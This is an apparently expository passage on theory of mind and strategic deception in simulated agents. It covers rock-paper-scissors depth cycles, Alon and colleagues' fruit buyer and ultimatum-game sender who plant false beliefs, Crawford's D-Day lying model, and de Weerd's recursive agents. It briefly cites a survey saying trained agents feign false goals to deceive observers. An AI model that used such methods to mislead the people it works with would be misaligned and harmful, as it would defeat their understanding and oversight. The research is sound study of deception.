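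Even in a hierarchy of reasoning depth, an agent can sometimes predict what an opponent will do without being able to represent the opponent's reasoning. The models an I-POMDP agent considers include subintentional ones, and one of these may be a simple machine that reproduces the opponent's pattern of behaviour. If a very deep buyer always opens 10% below the asking price, a shallow seller can learn to expect this without knowing why the buyer does it.

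### What a simulation has to get right

A deeper agent's list of candidate models includes the right model of the shallower agent, but the deeper agent can still pick the wrong one. Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens then. Suppose that level 0 always throws rock, and that every other player is certain that the opponent is exactly one level shallower. Level 1 then throws paper, level 2 scissors, level 3 rock and level 4 paper. The table gives the deeper player's result.

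| Deeper player | Against level 0 (rock) | Against level 1 (paper) | Against level 2 (scissors) | Against level 3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (paper) | Wins | | | |
| Level 2 (scissors) | Loses | Wins | | |
| Level 3 (rock) | Ties | Loses | Wins | |
| Level 4 (paper) | Wins | Ties | Loses | Wins |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player one level deeper than its opponent wins, a player two levels deeper loses, and a player three levels deeper ties, after which the cycle repeats. A level-3 player loses to a level-1 player because it correctly predicts what a level-2 player would do but is not facing one. The level-1 player wins without understanding its opponent at all. It plays paper because it expects a level-0 player to choose rock, and the level-3 player also chooses rock.

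The cycle also depends on how certain players are of their opponent's level. The level-2 player of the cognitive hierarchy puts 40% on level 0 and 60% on level 1. If level 0 always throws rock, level 1 throws paper, and scissors has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Paper beats level 0 and ties with level 1, so its expected score is 0.4. The level-2 player therefore throws paper and only ties with level 1. If level 0 throws at random, as many models assume, the cycle never starts, because level 1 has nothing to exploit and every throw is equally good.

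Agents that estimate their opponent's order from past play can avoid some of these mistakes, but they still have to know how the opponent learns. In the model of de Weerd and colleagues, which uses such agents, an agent with learning speed λ moves a fraction λ of its belief to whatever it has just seen. Each agent assumes that its opponent learns at the same speed as it does, and a deeper agent can lose the game because of this assumption.

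Suppose a first-order agent with learning speed λ = 0.2, which relies entirely on its first-order prediction, plays rock-paper-scissors against a zero-order opponent with λ = 0.6. The first-order agent has thrown paper for so long that the opponent is practically certain of paper, and then it throws rock once. It now thinks the opponent expects rock with probability 0.2 and paper with probability 0.8. An opponent with those beliefs would throw scissors, so the first-order agent throws rock again. But the opponent actually expects rock with probability 0.6, so it throws paper and wins. The first-order agent is exactly one order deeper and is otherwise right about how the opponent reasons, but it loses because it assumes the opponent learns as slowly as it does.

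An agent can also misjudge another by getting its goals wrong. A buyer who simulates a seller trying to get the highest price will misjudge one who would rather sell to a young family. An agent cannot always find the right model by watching, either. Albrecht and Stone note that learning a finite automaton that matches another agent's behaviour, even approximately, is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. They also note that early modelling methods assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed, to avoid tracking changes in it. A deceiver that makes the same assumption will mispredict its victim when the victim learns.

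In simulations, the deeper agent usually doesn't face these problems. In Alon and colleagues' bargaining game, the deceptive sender is DoM(1) and the receiver is DoM(0), so the sender's assumption about the receiver's level is correct. The receiver's choices are partly random, and the amount of randomness is common knowledge. Such a set-up can show how much an accurate simulation of the shallower agent helps, but not how often a deeper agent would have one.

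### When a false belief is useful

An accurate simulation does not by itself give the deeper agent a reason to deceive. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 3 if she chooses up and he chooses left, and 1 if she chooses down and he chooses right. Any other combination gives them nothing. If Ann is going to choose up and Bob wrongly expects down, he will choose right and both will get nothing. Ann does best if Bob reads her correctly, however much deeper than him she is. Alon and colleagues say that an agent has no incentive to hide or falsify information when the other agent shares its goal.

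When interests conflict, the deceiver also needs another type to imitate. It must be a type the victim already considers possible, because the victim's conclusions are limited to those types. The keen house buyer can pass for lukewarm only because the seller believes some buyers are lukewarm. If the seller were certain that every buyer was keen, a buyer who didn't ask for a second viewing would still look keen.

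The deceiver must also do better when the victim treats it as the imitated type than as its true type. Suppose the seller would accept $380,000 from a lukewarm buyer but hold out for $400,000 from a keen one. The keen buyer can then gain by looking lukewarm. But if the seller's bank will not approve a sale below $400,000, the buyer gains nothing, whatever the seller believes.

Imitation can also cost more than it saves. To look lukewarm, the buyer has to give up the second viewing. If that viewing had a 25% chance of revealing damage that would cost $100,000 to repair, and he could deduct the repair from his offer, skipping it costs him $25,000 on average. That is more than the $20,000 he hopes to save, so a buyer who understands the seller perfectly will ask for the viewing and let his interest show.

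### Noticing without understanding

The seller can notice that something is wrong using only the model it already has, but it needs a model of a buyer who anticipates the seller's inferences to understand what the keen buyer is doing. The claim that shallow agents cannot detect deception confuses failing to understand deception with failing to notice it.

The seller in the earlier example expects half of all buyers to ask for a second viewing. If ten buyers in a row don't, the probability of this under the seller's own model is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The seller can calculate this without any idea why the buyers didn't ask.

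A seller who only applies Bayes' rule will miss it. For each buyer, the seller compares the keen type with the lukewarm one and gets an 80% chance that the buyer is lukewarm. Checking whether either type fits the whole series well takes a separate calculation, but no deeper theory of mind. Alon and colleagues accept this. Soon after calling shallow agents doomed, they write that such agents may still notice a mismatch between expected and observed behaviour, and most of their paper is about a way to detect it.

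None of this guarantees that the victim will notice. If a seller meets only one buyer and he doesn't ask for a second viewing, the seller has seen nothing unusual. A deceiver who knows what would look suspicious can avoid it. If the victim's list includes a type that chooses every action with equal probability, all sequences of actions are equally probable under that type.

### Playing safe without a model

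In some games an agent can protect itself without noticing anything about its opponent. A player who throws at random in rock-paper-scissors has an expected score of zero against an opponent of any depth, because he wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time whatever the opponent throws. The opponent also cannot mislead him, because his throws don't depend on what he believes. De Weerd and colleagues point out that random play also guarantees an expected score of zero in a longer game, in which two players each spend five numbered tokens over five rounds and the higher token wins the round.

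Both are cases of minimax play, choosing the strategy with the best worst-case result. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average score that one player can guarantee and that the other can stop them from exceeding. The value need not be zero. In the earlier poker example, suppose each player put $1 into the pot. The player who can't see the other's hand can call half of all bets, and then loses 50 cents a hand on average, or less if the bettor plays badly. Bluffs will still win some hands, but a deeper bettor cannot increase the average loss. The player loses the 50 cents because they can't see the bettor's cards, and would lose the same amount if the two were equally deep.

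Although random play gives this protection, it gets only an average score in rock-paper-scissors programming competitions, because it never exploits a weak opponent. Albrecht and Stone report that researchers working on games such as chess likewise concluded that a program with information about its opponent's weaknesses can do better than one designed for a perfect opponent. People are also poor at producing random sequences, so someone who tries to randomise without dice will probably leave patterns that a deeper opponent can find.

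In mixed-motive games, the payoff that minimax play guarantees may be very small. A receiver in the ultimatum game is guaranteed nothing, since the sender may offer nothing, and a seller is guaranteed only to keep the house. Preparing for the worst can also prevent an outcome that both sides want. In the stag hunt, a hunter who assumes the worst about his partner always hunts rabbits, so two such hunters never catch a stag. Alon and colleagues therefore recommend minimax play against an unknown opponent in zero-sum games, but not in mixed-motive ones. A shallow agent thus has the most reason to rely on its beliefs about the other side when it is bargaining, and the most to lose if those beliefs are false.

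The argument supports only a weaker claim. An agent that considers only opponents shallower than itself cannot correctly identify a deeper one, and will tend to mistake it for some simpler type. The deeper agent can use this to mislead the shallower one if it knows how the shallower agent draws inferences, their interests conflict, and some type on the shallower agent's list is worth imitating. The deception lasts only as long as the shallower agent keeps acting on what its list of types implies.

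## How a deeper agent plants a false belief

Alon and colleagues (2023) built a small market that shows, move by move, how a deeper agent can use its model of a shallower agent to mislead it.

### The buyer who takes the wrong fruit

A buyer and a seller meet once. First, the buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, earning the value it puts on the fruit minus the distance walked. The seller watches, knowing both distances but not the values the buyer puts on the fruits. Next, the seller sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer buys one fruit and earns its value minus its price, while the seller earns the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices, so the seller can raise one price only by lowering the other.

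The ToM(−1) buyer treats its two choices as unrelated. Each time, it is more likely to pick the fruit with the higher value after costs. The ToM(0) seller starts by treating every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each value is from the fruit the buyer took, assuming a ToM(−1) buyer. It chooses the price that maximises the price times the probability that the buyer will pay it. If the buyer walked eight steps to an apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth about 8 or more to the buyer and charges just under 8.

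In a simplified case, the buyer always takes the better fruit and never chooses at random. The apple is worth 0.5 to the buyer and lies at distance 1. The orange is worth 9.5 and lies at distance 9. An honest buyer takes the orange and earns 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, because the apple would earn 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Only a buyer who values the orange at more than 9 would choose it. The seller can therefore be sure of selling the orange at 9, and any higher price would risk losing the sale and lower the seller's expected revenue. It charges 9, and the buyer earns another 0.5.

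If the buyer takes the apple instead, the seller learns only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer, which it already expected of nine buyers in ten. The apple now sells at a price of m with probability (10 − m)/9. The expected revenue, m(10 − m)/9, is largest when m is 5, so both fruits cost 5.

| First choice | Earned in stage one | Price of the orange | Earned in stage three | Total |
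|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The ToM(1) buyer discovers this by running the seller's inference and pricing in its own head for each possible first choice. In simplified notation, it values a first choice i at:

Q(i) = r(i) − d(i) + E[r(j) − m(j | i)]

Here r is the value of a fruit, d is its distance, j is the fruit the buyer will buy later, and m(j | i) is the price the seller will put on j after seeing the buyer take i. A ToM(−1) buyer considers only the first two terms. Alon and colleagues call the resulting move a gambit because the buyer gives up 1 point in the first stage to gain 4 in the third.

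In the simplified case, the buyer mainly hides its tastes and misleads the seller only a little, although the paper describes it as convincing the seller that it prefers apples. After the buyer takes the apple, the seller wrongly rules out the orange's true value, 9.5, but raises the chance that the buyer prefers apples only from 50% to 56%. Taking the apple moves the seller's beliefs by 0.15 bits, while taking the orange would have moved them by 3.3. Most of the buyer's gain comes from not revealing its tastes by taking the orange, because a seller who had seen nothing would also have charged 5. The pricing rule leaves out what the seller earns if the buyer buys the other fruit. If the seller counted that too, it would charge 4.75 for the orange, and the false belief would account for the last 0.25 of the price reduction.

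### The sceptical seller and the cornered buyer

At these distances every buyer does better by taking the apple, which earns at least 4 in total whatever the buyer's tastes, while taking the orange never earns more than 2. The full simulation, in which choices are partly random, gives a similar result. ToM(1) buyers take the apple when it is within about two steps, whether or not they like apples.

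The ToM(2) seller accounts for this by calculating how likely each choice is from the behaviour of a ToM(1) buyer instead of a ToM(−1) buyer. Its Bayesian update is otherwise the same as the ToM(0) seller's. Since a ToM(1) buyer would take a nearby apple whichever fruit it prefers, the seller learns nothing from seeing it do so. It therefore keeps its initial beliefs and prices the two fruits equally.

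In the simplified case, that means a price of 5, the same as the ToM(0) seller charged. By being sceptical, the seller avoids a false belief but earns nothing extra. It cannot go back to charging 9, because buyers who love oranges no longer reveal their preference by walking to the orange.

Scepticism also makes the seller infer a higher value when the buyer walks to the farther fruit. Suppose the apple is at distance 3 and the orange at distance 7. In the simplified version, a ToM(−1) buyer takes the orange if it is worth more than 7. A ToM(1) buyer takes it only if it is worth more than 8, because at lower values it earns more by eating the apple and buying the orange for 5 later. A ToM(2) seller who sees the buyer walk to the orange therefore charges 8, while a ToM(0) seller would charge 7. The shift is smaller in the full simulation, where a ToM(1) buyer becomes more likely than not to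 take a fruit at distance 7 once it values that fruit at about 7.5.

A ToM(3) buyer faces a seller who ignores signals that take little sacrifice to send and reacts strongly to those that take a lot. Alon and colleagues call this buyer "cornered". If it openly showed which fruit it preferred, the seller would charge far too much for that fruit, so it has to behave much like a ToM(1) buyer. It can deceive the seller only in small ways, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. With the orange at distance 7, the simplified ToM(3) buyer walks to it only if it is worth more than 8.5. The first round of strategic thinking raised this threshold from 7 to 8, and the second raises it by only half as much.

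This buyer maximises what it earns from fruit and, unlike the agents that Aitchison and colleagues trained, gets no bonus for misleading others. It hides its tastes because its model of the seller predicts that the seller would use them to raise the price. Alon and colleagues say that theory of mind alone does not produce this deception, which arises from combining it with the buyer's aim of maximising earnings. The deception also depends on the seller being able to watch the buyer's first choice, and on the buyer knowing this.

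### Posing as a sender who cannot be influenced

The buyer needs the false belief it planted to last only until the seller has set the prices. In a longer game, a deceiver has to profit from a false belief without destroying it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with twelve rounds of the ultimatum game between the same two players. In each round, the sender has one unit of money to divide.

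A DoM(0) receiver thinks it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. Another insists on keeping at least 0.1, and the third at least 0.5. These two open by offering nothing, then raise the offer after a rejection and lower it after an acceptance. Against either of them, the receiver does best to reject low offers until the sender stops improving them. Against the random sender, it does best to accept anything above its own minimum, because rejecting an offer doesn't affect the next one.

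A DoM(1) sender wants the receiver to accept anything, so it poses as random. One offer is enough to establish the disguise. A sender with a minimum offers the amount a with probability proportional to e^(−a/T), where the temperature T measures how random its choices are. In the main simulations T is 0.01. If offers come in steps of 0.1, such a sender opens with 0.1 instead of 0 only about once in 22,000 games, while a random sender opens with 0.1 once in 11. The receiver starts by giving each of the three types a probability of one third, so after an opening offer of 0.1 it calculates:

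P(random | 0.1) = (1/3 × 1/11) / (1/3 × 1/11 + 2/3 × 1/22,000) ≈ 0.999

An opening offer of 0 would have led to a probability of only 4%.

If the DoM(1) sender keeps making low offers of 0.1 in later rounds, each one strengthens the receiver's false belief that the sender is random, because a sender with a minimum would have gone back down to 0 once the receiver accepted 0.1. The repetition isn't evidence against the random type, because a random sender is as likely to make twelve identical offers as any other particular sequence of twelve.

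In the simulations, the DoM(1) sender opened with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then repeated the smallest offer that the receiver would accept. For example, a sender who offers 0.4 once and 0.1 eleven times keeps 10.5 of the 12 units, compared with 6 from an even split in every round. The receiver gets 1.5, though it had expected about 6 because a random sender gives away half the money on average.

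In their 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues report that, in a similar set of simulations, a sender with a minimum of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a minimum of 0.5 kept 70% more. The receiver considered the random type the most likely throughout all twelve rounds, even though it earned less than it expected. The defence that the paper later proposes uses this shortfall.

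The DoM(1) sender can disguise itself easily because the simpler senders are so predictable. When the 2024 study raised the temperature to 1, the DoM(0) receiver could barely tell the types apart, and although the DoM(1) sender still fooled it, the receiver was less certain of its false belief. At that temperature, a sender with a minimum opens with 0.4 nearly 10% of the time and a random sender about 9% of the time, so this generous offer barely helps the receiver tell them apart.

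### Turning the deception round

A DoM(2) receiver expects a DoM(1) sender to pose as random, and it can detect the pose. It also knows that the sender is trying to find the smallest offer the receiver will accept. The sender believes that it faces a DoM(0) receiver whose minimum is either 0 or 0.35. In the 2024 study, a DoM(2) receiver with a minimum of 0 therefore rejected low offers, as a receiver with a minimum of 0.35 would. The sender concluded that the receiver's minimum was 0.35 and offered more. If rejecting 0.1 in the first round raised the remaining eleven offers from 0.1 to 0.4, the receiver would give up 0.1 to gain 3.3.

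This mainly affected senders with a minimum of 0.5, since those with a minimum of 0.1 were already making better offers. The deeper receiver misled the sender and reduced the sender's advantage, but the sender still earned more because it never had to offer more than 0.4. The same suspicion costs a DoM(2) receiver money when the sender is as simple as it looks.

A bluff can also leave the bluffer exposed. The 2026 paper includes a zero-sum game in which chance selects one of two payoff tables for all twelve rounds. Each round, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. Neither learns the payoffs until the end, so the column player can infer the table only from the row player's moves. The numbers in the tables are what the column player pays the row player.

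| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A DoM(−1) row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. If the row player knows that table 1 applies, it expects 2 from the top row and 2/3 from the bottom row, so it plays top. In table 2 it plays bottom for the same reason. A DoM(0) column player who sees top therefore infers that table 1 applies, chooses the middle column and loses nothing.

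A DoM(1) row player in table 1 opens by playing bottom. The column player infers that they are playing table 2, chooses left expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. The row player loses nothing by bluffing as long as the column player avoids the right-hand column, but a DoM(2) column player recognises the bluff, chooses right, and wins 2 each round. The DoM(1) row player cannot model an opponent that recognises its bluff, so it attributes the surprising choice to chance and keeps bluffing. Playing top, as the DoM(−1) player does, would have been safer, because the worst result of that row in table 1 is zero.

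### Lying when talk is free

In all these games, the deceiver misleads by doing something that directly affects its own payoff, whereas a spoken lie has no such direct effect. To explain why such lies sometimes fool an enemy, *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) mixes rational players with players who reason for only a few steps. Its leading example is D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy.

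In the model, the sender announces an attack on Calais or Normandy and then attacks one of them. The receiver hears the announcement and defends one of them, without seeing where the attack will come. The sender gains nothing if the place it attacks is defended; otherwise it gains 1 at Normandy or a at Calais, where a is greater than 1 because an unexpected attack on Calais would have been easier. The receiver loses whatever the sender gains. Crawford (2001), in slides also titled *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, sets a at 1.4 for illustration.

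If both players are rational and know it, the announcement has no effect. The sender attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), or about 42%, and the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability. The sender's expected gain is a/(1 + a), or about 0.58.

Crawford then adds a population of players he calls mortal, who follow the usual level-k pattern for games with messages. At level 0, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. A level-1 sender lies, and a level-1 receiver expects a lie and assumes the opposite of what it hears. A level-2 sender tells the truth to fool a receiver who inverts messages, and a level-2 receiver goes back to believing. However many levels Crawford adds, every sender either tells the truth or lies, and every receiver either believes the message or inverts it. A level-3 sender behaves exactly like a level-1 sender, so it gains nothing from its two extra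 levels. All mortal senders attack Calais, the more valuable target, and differ only in what they announce.

The population also contains sophisticated players, which know how common each type is, including their own, but not which type they have met. They best-respond to the whole mixture, whereas the DoM agents are certain that their opponent is exactly one level below them.

In an invented population, 45% of receivers are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Among senders, 20% are truthful, 60% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. A sophisticated sender should lie, because believers outnumber inverters. If it announces Normandy and attacks Calais, it surprises only the believers and gains 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 on average. If it announces Calais and attacks Normandy, as the Allies did, it surprises the sophisticated receivers too and gains 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 on average, so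 this is its best plan.

The sophisticated receivers defend Calais knowing that the message may be a lie. When they hear "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a truthful one heading for Calais or a sophisticated one heading for Normandy. Defending Calais carries a 50% chance of losing 1, while defending Normandy carries a 50% chance of losing 1.4, so they defend Calais. Crawford says that rational players are not fooled in the sense that they judge these odds correctly, even though they sometimes defend the wrong place.

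The balance changes when sophisticated players are common. The last column of this table is for a population in which 60% of players in each role are sophisticated. Among the other 40%, there are three liars for every truthful sender and three believers for every inverter.

| Player | Expected payoff in the first population | Expected payoff with 60% sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful sender | 0.21 | 0.58 |
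| Lying sender | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Sophisticated sender | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Believing receiver | −1.04 | −0.58 |
| Inverting receiver | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Sophisticated receiver | −0.20 | −0.58 |

In the second population, sophisticated senders randomise so that 42% of all attacks target Calais after either announcement. A receiver then loses 0.58 on average whether it believes the announcement, inverts it or ignores it. Sophisticated receivers also randomise, so that 42% of all receivers defend Normandy after either announcement, and no sender can gain more than 0.58. Believers still form false beliefs when a liar addresses them, but they lose no more on average than they would by following any other rule. Having so many sophisticated players protects the naive ones from exploitation, although inverters did better in the first population.

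Sophisticated players have an advantage only when they are rare, so Crawford expects their share to grow until the advantage disappears. If sophistication takes extra effort, their share should stop growing a little before that. Either way, naive and sophisticated players can coexist indefinitely. Sophistication is also less demanding than it sounds, since in cases where nobody needs to randomise, a player can find the right strategy with at most three rounds of ruling out bad ones.

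### Why the feint was at Calais

In an earlier model by Hendricks and McAfee, the attacker splits a fixed force between two places and the defender sees only a noisy signal of the split. Deception also succeeds in equilibrium in this model, but the model treats the two places as identical, so it cannot explain why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais. Crawford adds that faking an attack took few resources in reality, so it was closer to talk than to moving a large part of an army.

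In his own model, the choice depends on how many receivers believe what they hear. A sophisticated sender who faces more believers than inverters prefers to feint at Calais when

a × r_b + r_i < 1

where r_b is the share of believers among receivers and r_i is the share of inverters. With a at 1.4 and three believers for every inverter, this holds as long as believers make up less than 58% of receivers. Above that, there are so many believers to surprise at Calais that the sender should announce Normandy instead. Crawford considers such a high share less realistic. If there are also three liars for every truthful sender, the feint at Calais further requires that fewer than 26% of senders are sophisticated. With more of them, receivers who heard "Calais" would sometimes defend Normandy.

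Crawford's model plausibly explains the choice to feint at Calais but does not test that explanation, because Crawford chose the proportions for illustration and did not estimate them from the behaviour of wartime commanders. Unlike an equilibrium between two fully rational players, the model makes the feint reasonable under a fairly wide range of assumptions.

### When the sacrifice is worth making

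The fruit buyer, the ultimatum-game sender and the Allied commander all face an opponent with conflicting interests and predictable responses, although the commander in Crawford's model can predict only the average response of a population. Each also gives something up: the buyer eats a fruit it dislikes, the ultimatum-game sender offers more than nothing, and the commander settles for a target worth 1 instead of 1.4.

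The buyer and the ultimatum-game sender make their sacrifice early, and it convinces the opponent because a greedy player, as the opponent models one, would not have made it. The Allied commander sacrifices nothing when he lies, but he does afterwards, when he attacks the less valuable place. A 1985 model by Sobel, which Crawford mentions as an alternative, is closer to the first two cases, though it uses words. In it, an enemy first builds a reputation as a friend over repeated dealings and later exploits it.

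The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for agents trained to deceive an observer. An agent can hide its goal by behaving ambiguously, or it can act as though it had a different goal. According to the survey, feigning a different goal often reduces the agent's short-term reward but has stronger and more lasting effects.

Misleading the other player is worthwhile only if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. The fruit buyer gives up 1 to gain 4. If the later purchase counted only a fifth as much, the gain would shrink to 0.8, and the buyer would do better to take the orange and reveal its taste. In a single round of the ultimatum game, a generous offer made only to look random would gain nothing. And once the seller has set its prices, even the ToM(1) buyer picks the better deal, because the seller's beliefs can no longer affect the price.

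## Contests and negotiations between simulated agents of different depth

The deceptive buyer and sender in Alon and colleagues' simulations are right about how deeply their opponents reason. De Weerd and colleagues did not give their agents this advantage in their 2013 study. Agents of different orders played each other repeatedly, and each had to judge from the other's moves how deeply it was reasoning. The study tested the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis by looking for competitive games in which deeper agents do better. Together with later bargaining studies at the University of Groningen, these simulations are the main test of whether agents that reason more deeply win.

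### An agent that keeps several predictions

An agent of order k keeps a separate set of beliefs for every order from zero to k. In rock-paper-scissors, its zero-order beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the opponent's next throw. Its first-order beliefs are the probabilities it thinks the opponent gives to the agent's next throw. Its second-order beliefs are the probabilities it thinks the opponent thinks the agent gives to the opponent's next throw. For each order above zero, the agent also keeps a confidence between 0 and 1, which reflects how well that order has predicted the opponent so far.

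The paper follows one second-order agent through a single game. It begins with these beliefs:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order beliefs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| First-order beliefs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second-order beliefs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

To make its first-order prediction, the agent takes the opponent's place and works out the best throw for someone with the first-order beliefs. Rock would score −0.4 on average, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1, so the agent predicts that the opponent will throw paper.

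For the second-order prediction, the agent treats the opponent as a first-order player who is trying to predict the agent's move. A player with the second-order beliefs would throw rock, so the agent thinks the opponent expects rock. It assumes the opponent has a confidence of 0.8 in this expectation and so puts an 88% probability on rock. An opponent that sure of rock would throw paper, so the prediction is the same at both orders.

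The agent then blends its predictions by multiplying its current probabilities by 1 − c, where c is its confidence in the new prediction, and adding c to the probability of the predicted throw. Blending the first-order prediction into the zero-order beliefs gives 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors. The agent has little confidence in its second-order prediction, so adding it raises paper only to 93.7%. The agent throws scissors, although its zero-order beliefs alone would have led it to throw paper.

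Suppose the opponent does throw paper. The agent updates its confidence in first-order theory of mind at its learning speed λ:

c′ = (1 − λ)c + λ if the prediction was right

c′ = (1 − λ)c if the prediction was wrong

At a learning speed of 0.6, the confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.96. A wrong prediction would have cut it to 0.36. The second-order prediction was also right, but the agent's confidence in it stays at 0.1 because confidence in a higher order of theory of mind grows only when that order predicts correctly and the lower orders do not. This rule makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent.

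The agent updates its beliefs at the same speed. After seeing paper, it raises its zero-order probability of paper from 0.3 to 0.72. Because it threw scissors, it now thinks the opponent expects scissors with probability 0.64 instead of 0.1. An agent with a learning speed of 1 bases its beliefs only on the last game, and one with a learning speed of 0 never updates them.

When two agents first meet, their beliefs are random and all their confidences are zero. An agent of any order therefore starts out playing like a zero-order agent and uses its deeper models only once they have proved useful.

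### Four zero-sum games

The agents played ordinary rock-paper-scissors and three other games. One reason for the variants was that rock-paper-scissors has only three possible throws, while a third-order agent makes four predictions of the next throw, one at each order from zero to three. Deep agents might therefore do badly simply because their predictions overlap. Elemental rock-paper-scissors avoids this problem with five throws (wood, metal, fire, water and earth), each of which loses to exactly one other.

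Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock also has five throws, but each loses to two others. A player who expects paper can answer with scissors or lizard and has no reason to prefer either. De Weerd and colleagues expected this choice to make opponents harder to predict and theory of mind less useful.

The fourth game, Limited Bidding, is the five-round token game mentioned earlier. The tokens are worth 1 to 5, so a player who spends the 5 in the first round cannot lose that round but is weaker in the other four. The best possible result is to win four rounds and lose one, for a score of 3.

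In the three rock-paper-scissors games, each trial consisted of 20 games against the same opponent, and the scores are averages over 500 trials. Limited Bidding takes longer to learn, so its trials lasted 50 games, and its scores are averages over 50 trials. For every pairing, de Weerd and colleagues varied both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, for 2,601 combinations. The table shows the results when one agent was exactly one order deeper than the other.

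| Deeper agent against shallower agent | Rock-paper-scissors | Elemental version | Lizard-Spock version | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order against zero order | Clear win if the deeper agent's learning speed is above 0.1 | Clear win, by slightly less | Usually a win, by less | Win if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second order against first order | Clear win, by slightly less | Clear win | Win if its learning speed is above 0.7, but can lose at low speeds | Win if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
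| Third order against second order | Narrow win, with some losses | Narrow win | Better against slow learners, poor against fast ones | Very narrow win |
| Fourth order against third order | Faster learner wins | Faster learner wins | Faster learner usually wins | Mostly ties |

First-order agents did best when both players learned quickly, winning almost every game of rock-paper-scissors. A zero-order opponent with a learning speed of 1 always expects the agent to repeat its last throw, so the agent can easily predict the opponent's next throw. A slow learner's expectations are more evenly spread, so a tiny difference between two probabilities can decide its throw, and the first-order agent often predicts the wrong one. A first-order agent that does not learn repeats the same throw and loses nearly every game, even to a zero-order opponent.

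The agents assume that their opponents learn at the same speed as they do. First-order agents did better when the two speeds matched in the lizard-Spock version, but not in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the assumption made little difference on average. In the lizard-Spock version, a zero-order opponent with a learning speed of 1 has two equally good answers to the agent's last throw and picks one at random. A first-order agent that learns more slowly expects one particular answer and is wrong half the time.

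In Limited Bidding, where the best possible score is 1, second-order agents averaged 0.13 less against first-order opponents than first-order agents did against zero-order ones. The drop at third order was larger. Third-order agents averaged more than 0.1 only against a second-order opponent that never learned. Against all the others, they led by less than a third of a round per game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a fast-learning third-order agent could even lose to a slow-learning second-order one.

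Deeper theory of mind was also not always the best use of an agent's resources. In further experiments, de Weerd and colleagues found that agents playing simple games such as rock-paper-scissors seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its mind. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not provide.

### Why the third order gains so little

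In elemental rock-paper-scissors, which has five throws, third-order agents did better against opponents that never learned, but they still beat learning second-order opponents only narrowly. This suggests that a shortage of throws is not the main reason for the narrow margin. De Weerd and colleagues think the margin is narrow because of how the second-order opponent reacts when its model of the third-order agent fails.

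At the start, both agents play like zero-order agents. First-order models predict this play correctly, so both agents gain confidence in them and begin to play like first-order agents. Second-order models then become accurate, and both agents begin to play like second-order agents. Only a third-order model can predict a second-order player, so all of the second-order opponent's predictions now fail. It loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a zero-order agent.

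The third-order agent tries to exploit this by playing at first order. But the opponent's second-order model can predict first-order play, so the opponent regains its confidence and changes strategy again. The third-order agent has a correct model of everything the opponent does, but by the time it identifies the opponent's current strategy, the opponent is often switching to another.

The same reasoning suggests why second-order agents beat first-order ones more easily. A first-order opponent also falls back to zero-order play when its predictions fail, and the second-order agent again responds by playing at first order. But the opponent has no model of a first-order player, so it doesn't change its strategy again and remains easy to exploit.

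The shallower agent can remove most of its second-order opponent's advantage just by abandoning predictions that fail, even though the opponent is trying to win, not to be unpredictable. A shallower agent can therefore limit a deeper one's gains without understanding it, at least when it plays the same opponent repeatedly and learns the result of every game.

### Larger differences in depth

Agents more than one order deeper than their opponents did about as well as agents one order deeper. In rock-paper-scissors between players with fixed levels, by contrast, a player two levels deeper than its opponent loses. When a third-order agent faces a zero-order one, its first-order predictions turn out to be correct, so it becomes confident in them and plays like a first-order agent instead of treating its opponent as second-order.

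Agents without this flexibility score worse when they overestimate others. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij fixed each agent's order in a bargaining game in which two agents compete to trade with a third. Against a zero-order rival, a first-order agent scored more than second-, third- or fourth-order agents, which were preparing for a more sophisticated rival than they faced. A deep agent therefore needs a way to find out how shallow its opponent is, which the confidences provide in the 2013 model.

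### Bargaining with a hidden goal

The Groningen group used Colored Trails, a board game designed for studying negotiation, to see what depth does when both sides can gain. Players cross a board of coloured tiles and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Before moving, they can trade chips.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, simulated a two-player version. Both players start in the centre of a five-by-five board with four random chips, and each has a secret goal on one of the 12 tiles at least three steps away. A player earns 100 points for each step towards its goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns making offers until one accepts or walks away, and both lose a point each round. Both can often gain by trading because they need different colours, but they also compete for spare chips.

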